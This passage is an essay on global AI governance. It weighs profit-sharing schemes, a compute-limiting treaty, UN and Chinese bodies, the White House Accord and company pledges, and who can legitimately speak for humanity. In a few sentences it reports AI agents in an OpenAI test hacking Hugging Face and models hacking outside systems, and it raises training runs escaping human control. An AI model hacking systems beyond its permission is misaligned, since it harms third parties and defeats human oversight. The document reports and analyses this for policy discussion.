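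Defenders can reply that AI developers use earlier work much more directly than other inventors do, and that nobody can calculate how much any one page contributed to a model. The High Seas Treaty's negotiators had a similar problem with digital sequence information, and chose a payment that requires no tracing. The training-data argument is therefore a fairly good reason to share some of the proceeds. It is a weaker reason for common ownership, because chips, electricity and engineers' work also went into the model. The argument also doesn't establish how large humanity's share should be.

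### The Pope's doctrine of shared goods

Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion that doesn't depend on who contributed. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on AI that applies an older doctrine, the universal destination of goods, to technology. Under this doctrine, God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, so every person has a right to use them. Private property is legitimate as a way of looking after goods, but it is "always subordinate" to this purpose. Leo extends the doctrine to "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data", and objects when a few people hold these without sharing them adequately.

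Unlike common heritage, the doctrine lets owners keep their property. A company may own an algorithm, but it has a duty to use it for the common good, and governments may tax and regulate it to that end. Leo XIV calls for more effective international institutions and says a handful of actors should not dictate how the world governs data and algorithms. But he also holds that people should make decisions at the level closest to those affected, which would limit what a world authority could do.

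In *Pope Leo: AI Wealth Must Be Universally Shared*, Gardels interprets the encyclical as support for universal basic capital, under which everyone would own some capital from the start. He and his colleagues had presented a similar idea at the Vatican the previous October. The passages he quotes call for growth that includes the poor "from the outset", but they don't mention giving everyone capital.

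People who reject the theology can reach much the same conclusion through human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. René Cassin, one of its drafters, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument from rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. It supports a claim to medicine and schooling much better than a claim to an equal share of a company's profits.

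### Five differences between AI and the seabed

Nodules lay on the ocean floor before anyone thought of mining them, whereas an advanced model exists only because someone paid to build it. If a treaty took every new model from its developer, investors would have little reason to fund the next one. Inventors can also hide what they make. The Chamberlens, a London family who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s, kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died who might have been saved. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast them with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. The fact that AI has to be built is therefore a strong objection to common ownership of new models, but a weak one to sharing their benefits. UNCLOS rewards miners' effort by giving them title to the nodules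 they lift, and still requires them to share revenue.

AI's location is a bigger problem for the analogy. States applied common heritage where no state had authority, but a data centre in Texas already has an owner and is under a government's authority. UNCLOS left the minerals nearer shore to coastal states. *The New Institute's Planetary Commons* presents research arguing that the global commons should include the natural systems that keep the Earth stable, even inside national borders. That is a proposal rather than existing law, and it concerns systems that no company built. AI could therefore become common heritage only if the states that host it agreed. Without agreeing to that, they could still accept shared rules or make payments, as the High Seas Treaty's rich members do.

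Models are easier to share than hardware because they can be copied. Two countries can run copies of the same model, but they can't both use the same unit of electricity or the full capacity of the same chip at once. Garrido-Merchán points out that somebody still has to store, document and update even freely copied material. The analogy with common heritage still holds, but different parts of AI need different rules. Open licences suit harmless models and data. The system of reserved positions in geostationary orbit is a better precedent for chips. A government could similarly reserve computing time for researchers in poor countries, though this would be of little use to a country without trained engineers.

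AI companies also already have customers, shareholders and large revenues, whereas the seabed has never had a commercial mine. This makes agreement harder because specific people would lose money they now expect to receive, though it is not an objection in principle to sharing. Because the revenues already exist, a levy on AI could start raising money as soon as it took effect.

The last difference is that AI can harm people who never use it. Someone without a computer could still die in a pandemic that a terrorist engineered with AI, and a share of the profits would not make up for that. Common heritage regimes include rules against harm, such as requirements for peaceful use and protection of the marine environment, so the analogy still holds, but preventing harm would have to come before sharing benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international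 obligation to regulate AI, based on the precautionary principle that governments should act against serious possible harm before the science is certain. The article finds support for applying the principle outside environmental law, but it also cites a World Trade Organization panel's 2006 observation that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general customary law.

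### Benefits, access and dangerous development

A regime could make AI's benefits common, or access to the technology, or decisions about dangerous development. Each has its own precedents.

| What states would hold in common | Closest existing rule | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Yearly payments by rich members of the High Seas Treaty; the ISA's claim to mining revenue | A levy on governments or on AI profits | Payments large enough to matter |
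| Access | Public collections of samples and genetic sequences; reserved orbital positions | Open basic components; reserved computing time | Nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release |
| Decisions about dangerous development | The ban on mining in Antarctica; the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Limits on training the most capable systems | Companies would have to stop work already under way |

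These aims can conflict. Anyone who receives a model's weights can study it and adapt it to local needs, but can also remove its safeguards, so a regime that maximised access could make restraint impossible. Sharing profits could also undermine restraint, because an AI authority that earned money from the industry it regulated would, like the ISA, have a reason to approve risky projects. It would be safer to have one body collect and distribute money and another decide what developers may build, and to make access depend on how dangerous a system is.

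Governments could share AI's benefits through taxes or contracts, and access to it through licences, without changing who owns it. Only shared decisions about danger would require something like the ISA's power to refuse permission.

### A treaty of restraint

The clearest example of shared restraint is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until it can be built safely. They think this could take decades.

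The draft would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion) would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10^22 would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the legal maximum, so its developer could not lawfully train another like it. People could keep using existing models.

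The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computation. Inspectors would mainly track chips, which are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside a monitored facility.

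The draft's central obligation is only a duty to abstain, like the Antarctic mining ban. The draft includes no joint AI project like the proposed Intelsat for AGI, and no scheme for sharing profits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but as inducements to join rather than as shares in a common resource.

States have accepted such duties mostly when they had little to give up, but the AI treaty would halt the central work of some very valuable companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

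The draft is closer to a regime that protects mankind than to one in which mankind decides. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China, because they lead in AI and a smaller council could change the rules faster. Other powerful states might join later. A country threatened by superintelligence would benefit from the ban even without a seat on the council, but it could not stop the two founders from relaxing it.

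### The Windfall Clause

Companies could share the benefits of AI without common ownership by promising part of their profits in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any unprecedentedly large profit. It suggests a rough threshold of a yearly profit equal to 1 percent of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

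Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

Suppose world product is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about $26 per person if divided equally among eight billion people.

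| Company's yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9 percent | About $1 |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5 percent | About $26 |
| $10 trillion | $1.81 trillion | 18 percent | About $226 |
| $20 trillion | $6.81 trillion | 34 percent | About $851 |

The payments depend heavily on one company earning most of the profit. If ten companies each made $200 billion in profit, their combined profit would also be $2 trillion, but each would owe only $1 billion, or $10 billion in total. A company with large revenues and no profit would owe nothing, even if its products had put millions of people out of work.

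O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, so that a company could not avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary. They also consider that a signatory might sell its AI to a company that had not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing by accepting less than the AI was worth. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that companies would find other loopholes.

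Persuading companies to sign is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the promise would attract staff and reduce the risk of punitive taxes, while costing little because a windfall was unlikely. They put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value for a company with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060. On the same assumptions, a 20 percent chance would raise the cost to about $13 billion. They acknowledged that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely.

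Even a generous payment would be a gift the company chose to make, on terms it helped write. Developing countries rejected this kind of arrangement in the seabed talks, where they wanted a share by right. The clause's own precedents include a 1946 offer by Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that had made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. The company offered the colonial government money for social welfare in Congo, but the governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much it had earned. The Congolese had no enforceable claim against the company or the governor.

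### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes instead that one or more private companies develop AGI, regulated by the country where they are based, and sell shares to people and governments everywhere. Rival powers could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes.

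Under Bostrom's proposal, a shareholder's portion of the profits could differ from their portion of the votes. In his example, anyone could buy a Class A share with one vote, while a Class C share, which founders might hold, would carry 1,000. If the public owned a million Class A shares and the founders owned 2,000 Class C shares, the founders would have about 0.2 percent of the shares and two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that ideally many people would share in both the profits and the votes.

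His argument for fairness begins with the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States, whom an American government project would exclude. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches one when a single person has everything. World share ownership has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned would have a coefficient of 0.96.

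Open Global Investment looks only slightly better than nationalisation in this comparison, and an American national project is a low standard of global fairness. An equal share for every person would score zero. Bostrom replies that more inclusive models, such as a UN project, may have little chance of adoption, and that taxes, charities and public investment funds could spread the gains further. His model also uses existing company law, so it could begin without a treaty.

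But the opportunity to buy shares is worth little to the one in ten people who live on less than about $3 a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that opportunity is not enough and that everyone should actually benefit. Open Global Investment would also protect the fortunes of founders and early investors, who may have become rich by risking everyone else's safety.

Foreign investors would also have to trust the US government. If AGI became decisive for national security, the government might seize the company or stop it from selling its best systems abroad. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres overseas and letting groups of countries switch off those in the United States if the US government broke its promises. He admits that China might still build its own AGI. Shareholders everywhere would have some influence over safety, but people without shares would have to rely mainly on regulation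 by the US government, which most of them cannot vote for.

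## Who could credibly speak for humanity on AI

Bostrom's plan would leave most people relying on a government they cannot vote for. A treaty to limit AI or share its benefits would raise a similar problem, because somebody would have to negotiate and apply it for them. By late 2026 several bodies claimed to act for humanity on AI or were making decisions that affected everyone.

| Claimant | Who authorised it | Who is left out | Whom it answers to | Power over AI developers |
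|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its scientific panel | 193 member states | Peoples without a state, and citizens whose governments do not represent them | Member states | None directly |
| UN Security Council | The UN Charter | 178 UN members at any one time | Its members, above all the five with vetoes | Could bind every state if none of the five objected |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | The United States and the rest of the G7 | Its members, with China as host | Only what its members accept |
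| White House Accord | The US president and six companies | Every other government, and Congress | American voters and shareholders, indirectly | Voluntary promises |
| AI companies | Their founders and directors | Nearly everyone | Directors, investors and the law | Full control of their own systems |
| The Vatican | The cardinals who elect the pope | Non-Catholics, and most Catholics | No outside body | Persuasion |
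| Campaigners and scientists | Their supporters | Everyone who did not sign | Supporters and donors | Persuasion |
| Citizens' assemblies | Whoever organises them | Everyone the lottery does not pick | Usually the organisers | None, unless a government promises to act |

### The United Nations

The UN has the broadest membership of these claimants, but experts serving in a personal capacity wrote its first major plan for AI, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They consulted more than 500 specialists and received over 250 written submissions. They described the report as a majority consensus that did not commit their employers.

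"Governing AI for Humanity", a 2024 UN report, objected mainly that most of the world had no part in existing efforts to govern AI. It compared seven initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group but none of the 29 in its Western group. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. No other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which consists of those seven countries. The choice of initiatives explains the figure of 118 less easily, since the summit hosts could have invited more governments.

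The advisers made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would have power over companies. The advisers did not propose an agency that could inspect developers or enforce rules, because they thought large international institutions were hard to build. They added that this judgement might change if the risks became more acute.

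Governments have since adopted parts of the plan. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by an overwhelming vote, despite strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). That vote gave the panel a better mandate than the earlier advisers had, but the mandate is limited to assessing evidence.

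The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, nearly two years after the advisers had recommended it. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Chief Urges Global Oversight of AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the meeting that "an experiment is being run on our own societies". Governments, companies and campaigners could all speak there, but the Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than twenty countries have nominated centres for the training network and that Guterres planned to present recommendations for the fund. He also pointed out that a third of humanity is still offline. Those people can hardly follow a debate about AI or influence it, except through their governments.

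AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly that September. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the scientific panel warned on Monday that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

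The heads of three AI companies addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as telling the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Amodei also wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

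Their request carried little risk for the companies, since the American government had just ruled out the kind of body that could have granted it. Still, it weakens the argument that governments should leave AI to the people who understand it, because two of those people asked for outside limits. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, made this point at the meeting. He promised to put common safety standards at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

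The two leading AI powers gave different answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", and instead offered allies a share of AI's benefits. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, said countries should be free to choose their own technology and should promote open-source models. He warned against cliques and "digital hegemony". Neither proposed that the Council limit what developers may build.

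The UN Security Council has the legal power to bind every state on AI. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and it could in principle require states to license dangerous AI work. But most countries have no seat among its fifteen members, and the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to restrain, can each veto its decisions. The General Assembly includes almost every country but cannot bind any of them on AI.

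Even in forums that include companies and campaigners, governments have the final say. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that states control the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of the resulting commitments, which are mostly non-binding. This gives the UN's work a clear line of authority, but it also means that the UN represents people only as well as their governments do, which is why Buchanan and Keohane rejected state consent as a sufficient test of legitimacy.

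### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China formally proposed its own international AI organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

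By 9 November the World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a state news agency report, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China would now push to get the organisation running.

The founding agreement commits the organisation to AI that is safe and fair and serves "the benefit of all humanity", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The headline credits mankind with what 29 governments did. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*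 (2026) notes, however, that it is outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023. His presence gave it some standing, but UN members had not voted for it.

The best argument for the organisation is that it gives a founding role to governments from regions largely missing from the earlier initiatives. Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, joined at the start, so its membership extends beyond authoritarian governments friendly to China. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among the members named so far. Other members will struggle to hold China to account, much as Intelsat's smaller owners struggled to outvote the United States in 1964.

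The organisation's plans focus more on spreading AI than on restraining it. China's foreign ministry wants it to concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, and Xi has promised them 5,000 training places over five years. The training could be useful, but it would not stop a dangerous project. The organisation has no authority over American companies, and China can already regulate its own. It would add real restraint only if China let the other members inspect Chinese developers or block their work.

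### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting international governance of AI, President Trump brought the leading American developers to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws or regulations.

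The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution limits those in power through rules that courts can apply. Congress did not vote on the accord, and no other country took part. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

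The accord may still affect developers sooner than anything the UN has done, because all six companies are American. If the outside evaluators are independent and publish what they find, people in other countries will learn something about systems that could harm them. But they would have no way to challenge a company's decision, and the companies could abandon their promises without breaking any law.

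The American government has the most power over the leading developers, but its claim to represent humanity is weak. The president answers to American voters, and Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Under Kratsios's offer to share benefits with allies and partners, the United States would decide who counts as a partner and how much they receive.

### Companies that promise to benefit humanity

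In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a trustee's duty to put someone else's interests first. The company promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid unduly concentrating power. It also promised that if another project shared its values and came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

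OpenAI has a formal duty to humanity, but humanity did not appoint it and cannot sue it for breaching that duty. A nonprofit foundation oversees the company and is supposed to keep it to its mission, but the directors' authority has proved fragile. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Whether or not dismissing him was wise, the people with the formal duty to humanity could not enforce their decision against the opposition of employees and investors.

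Other companies have tried to build in a stronger check. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The trust could protect the company's mission from investors, but it doesn't give the public a role, because the trustees choose their own successors.

The case for taking these promises seriously is that only the developers can see their systems every day and stop a project within hours. A sincere company could restrain itself years before a treaty came into force. But competition discourages restraint. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. He also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its draft share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path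 to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors can decline to buy shares because of that warning, but the rest of humanity still bears the risk.

Malaysia's objection to self-appointed trustees with a material interest fits AI companies even better than it fitted the Antarctic states.

### The Pope, petitions and assemblies chosen by lot

The Pope has less material interest in AI than the companies or the leading governments, since the Vatican neither builds advanced systems nor expects to profit much from them. Leo XIV's encyclical, which teaches that private property must serve everyone, is addressed to the whole human family, and about 1.4 billion Catholics recognise its authority to varying degrees. But he was elected by 133 cardinals, all of them men, and no outside body can remove him. The Vatican can speak at the UN as an observer but has no vote. In 2020 it persuaded Microsoft and IBM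 to sign ethical principles for AI, but it had no means of enforcing them.

Scientists and campaigners have no electorate either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads, published a letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, or roughly four in every million people alive. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) credits the letter with influencing the agenda of the first AI safety summit, in Britain, but notes that the letter produced no regulation. After the General Assembly's debates in September 2026, Aguirre called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that refuse basic safety rules from their markets.

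The value of such groups lies in what they find out and the objections they raise, so counting signatures is the wrong way to judge them. Their weakness is that they choose which interests to press, and the groups with the richest donors may be heard most.

A citizens' assembly aims to represent the whole public more closely. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, give them time to hear from experts on different sides, and ask for their recommendations. Members don't have to raise campaign money or seek re-election, and they can study a subject that most voters know little about.

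The best-known attempt to do this for the whole world was the Global Assembly of 2021, which dealt with climate change. Organisers picked 100 locations by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex and education. They met online for several weeks, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Each member stood for almost 80 million people. Governments had not promised to act on the declaration, and few people knew the assembly existed.

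One of the larger international exercises on AI was a forum that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023. 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small online groups. Majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive effect. They were willing to let chatbots resemble humans and learn from past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

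The forum shows that large groups of strangers can discuss technical choices across borders. However, its sponsor was a company with a product to sell, its participants came from four fairly rich or middle-income countries, and its questions were about how chatbots should behave. An assembly could claim to speak for humanity much more convincingly if its members came from all over the world, set part of their own agenda and could ask whether anyone should build a more powerful system at all. Governments would also need to promise to respond publicly to its recommendations. Even then, people the lottery didn't choose could not vote its members out.

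### What theorists require and whom people trust

Much writing on AI governance judges institutions by whether they prevent harm. Erman and Furendal (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that this leaves out how decisions are made. They start from the view that legitimate political authority needs at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. On this view, benevolent engineers who made excellent rules for everyone would still lack the right to impose them. Experts could legitimately carry out only the tasks that a democratic process had given them.

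That standard is demanding, since no world parliament exists to assign the tasks. Applied strictly, it would count against every claimant in the table. A defender of the White House Accord could fairly argue that people facing an urgent danger should accept protection from whoever can provide it. This argument is stronger under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which gives weight to benefits that people could not get otherwise. However, their standard also requires openness to outsiders, so urgency could justify acting before everyone has agreed but not acting in secret.

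*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) separates explaining which arrangements emerge from deciding which are appropriate. Natorski reports that Tallberg and colleagues classify these arrangements by, for example, whether authority is central or scattered, whether commitments are binding, and whether the arrangements come from governments or private bodies. The newest claimants differ on these points, since the accord is voluntary and partly private while China's organisation rests on a treaty between states. Neither gives outsiders a formal way to contest a developer's decisions.

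Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the sociological sense, meaning whether people believe an authority is legitimate. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 55 percent for respondents' own governments and 53 percent for the European Union, but 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, the two countries with the most capable AI developers.

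People may trust a government to regulate AI well without accepting that it may regulate everyone, and the survey did not ask about the UN. Opinions of the United States and China may also reflect views of their leaders or foreign policy more than views on AI. Still, the results suggest that an arrangement run by either country alone would start with little public confidence abroad. In another survey, of 47 countries, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that about three-quarters of people wanted international laws on AI. Majorities can therefore want international rules while trusting their own governments most, which favours rules that states agree on together and apply at home.

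### One body, a club or divided roles

Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for new AI institutions, with functions ranging from scientific advice to emergency response. Most of the disagreement about representation is about whether everyone should join one organisation, a few capable states should begin without the rest, or different bodies should do different jobs.

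**One universal body** would treat every country as an equal member. Völkerrechtsblog describes a version that uses the name of China's organisation but would be much stronger than the one China has described so far. States would first sign a general convention, then add binding rules in later protocols as they agreed on them. Every state would have an equal place in the main assembly, expert committees would draft safety standards, and a council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice. Rich members would pay into a technology-transfer fund, and members would share a pool of computing power.

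The best argument for this design is that AI crosses borders easily, so developers could move to avoid rules that only some countries accept. People at risk would also be represented, at least by their governments, when others decided how much risk to run. The design borrows a mild way to get compliance from civil aviation, where a country that departs from an international standard has to notify the others. States may follow a rule just to avoid having to give that notice.

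The best objection is that the United States, the leading AI developer, has said it will not accept such a body. A universal organisation without it would regulate nearly every country except the one that matters most. Völkerrechtsblog concedes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took years to conclude and that its members' differing interests often produce deadlock. A slow start is especially harmful for AI because the systems negotiators have in mind when talks begin may be obsolete by the time the rules take effect.

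**A club of capable states that later opens** could move faster. A few governments control the most advanced developers and the supply of chips, so an agreement among them would achieve more than one signed by a hundred other states. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the example of ITER, a fusion project in which rivals share a costly technology. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. The European Union has about 45 percent of the vote and each other member has about 10 percent, but many decisions need unanimity.

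ITER is encouraging evidence that these governments can accept unequal votes, but it is an easier case than AI. A fusion experiment that may take decades to yield benefits gives no member a sudden advantage over the rest, whereas advanced AI might. The best objection to a club is that founders who promise to admit others later may have no reason to keep that promise once their AI makes them much richer and stronger. Antarctica's voting states did admit newcomers over several decades, but they can still refuse an applicant for political reasons. An AI club could reduce this danger by writing precise entry conditions into its founding treaty and admitting without a vote any country that met them. Those conditions would have to be about safety, because requiring members to own advanced AI would reward countries for joining the race.

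**Divided roles** would match each task to a different source of authority. Ho and colleagues, as summarised by Natorski, suggest four bodies: one to establish what scientists know about advanced AI, one to set standards, one to widen access and one to work on safety. In a simpler version, an expert panel would give advice, a second body would set limits and a third, with universal membership, would share benefits.

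Dividing the jobs among separate bodies means that no single body has to be good at everything. Scientists need independence more than they need an electorate. A body that sets limits needs the agreement of the governments that can enforce them, while every country has a fair claim to a say in how money is distributed. Part of this structure already exists, since the UN has its scientific panel and is planning a fund, though the fund would depend on contributions. Separating the jobs would also avoid the International Seabed Authority's conflict of interest.

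Critics can object that dividing authority would look inclusive but leave power with a small club of states. Capable states would probably control the body that set limits, and that body would make the decisions on which everyone's safety depended. Everyone else would get reports and payments.

Links between the bodies could answer part of this objection. If the scientific panel found that a new kind of training run carried a serious risk of escaping human control, the treaty could require the limit-setting body to suspend such runs for sixty days or explain publicly why it would not. The treaty could also let a majority of all member states demand a review. These powers would force the capable states to give reasons that outsiders could test, though a small country still could not decide the outcome. The powerful states would have to accept these links at the start, when they still needed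 something from the others.

### People who are not yet born

None of these designs gives future generations a say, though they may have the most at stake. The UN's advisers said the risks of climate change had been passed on to future generations, and warned against doing the same with AI. Future people cannot vote, sign an agreement or join an assembly, so somebody living would have to act for them.

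Malta, which had put common heritage on the UN's agenda, proposed before the 1992 Rio environmental conference that an official guardian speak for future generations in international bodies. Governments did not create the position. They adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, but it is not binding.

Some countries have tried similar offices at home. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could delay a bill by asking for time to examine it. Parliament did not renew the post after the first term. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who advises and reviews public bodies but cannot overrule them. These cases suggest that a guardian with enough power to obstruct politicians may not last, but two cases are too few to establish this.

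A guardian representing future people on AI would also have to decide what they want. They have an interest in not inheriting a disaster and in the medicines and wealth that safe AI could produce, so both sides of the argument over slowing AI down could claim to speak for them. An assembly that assigned some members to argue as people living in 2100 would have the same problem, since those members could only imagine what such people would say.

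It is easier to identify decisions that future people could not undo, whatever they valued, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model, giving one country permanent control of advanced AI or building a system that nobody can shut down. A treaty could require a larger majority and a waiting period for such decisions, and give a guardian the right to trigger the wait. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI finds a cure. The guardian should therefore only be able to postpone a decision for a fixed time, and the reasons on both sides should be made public before the vote.
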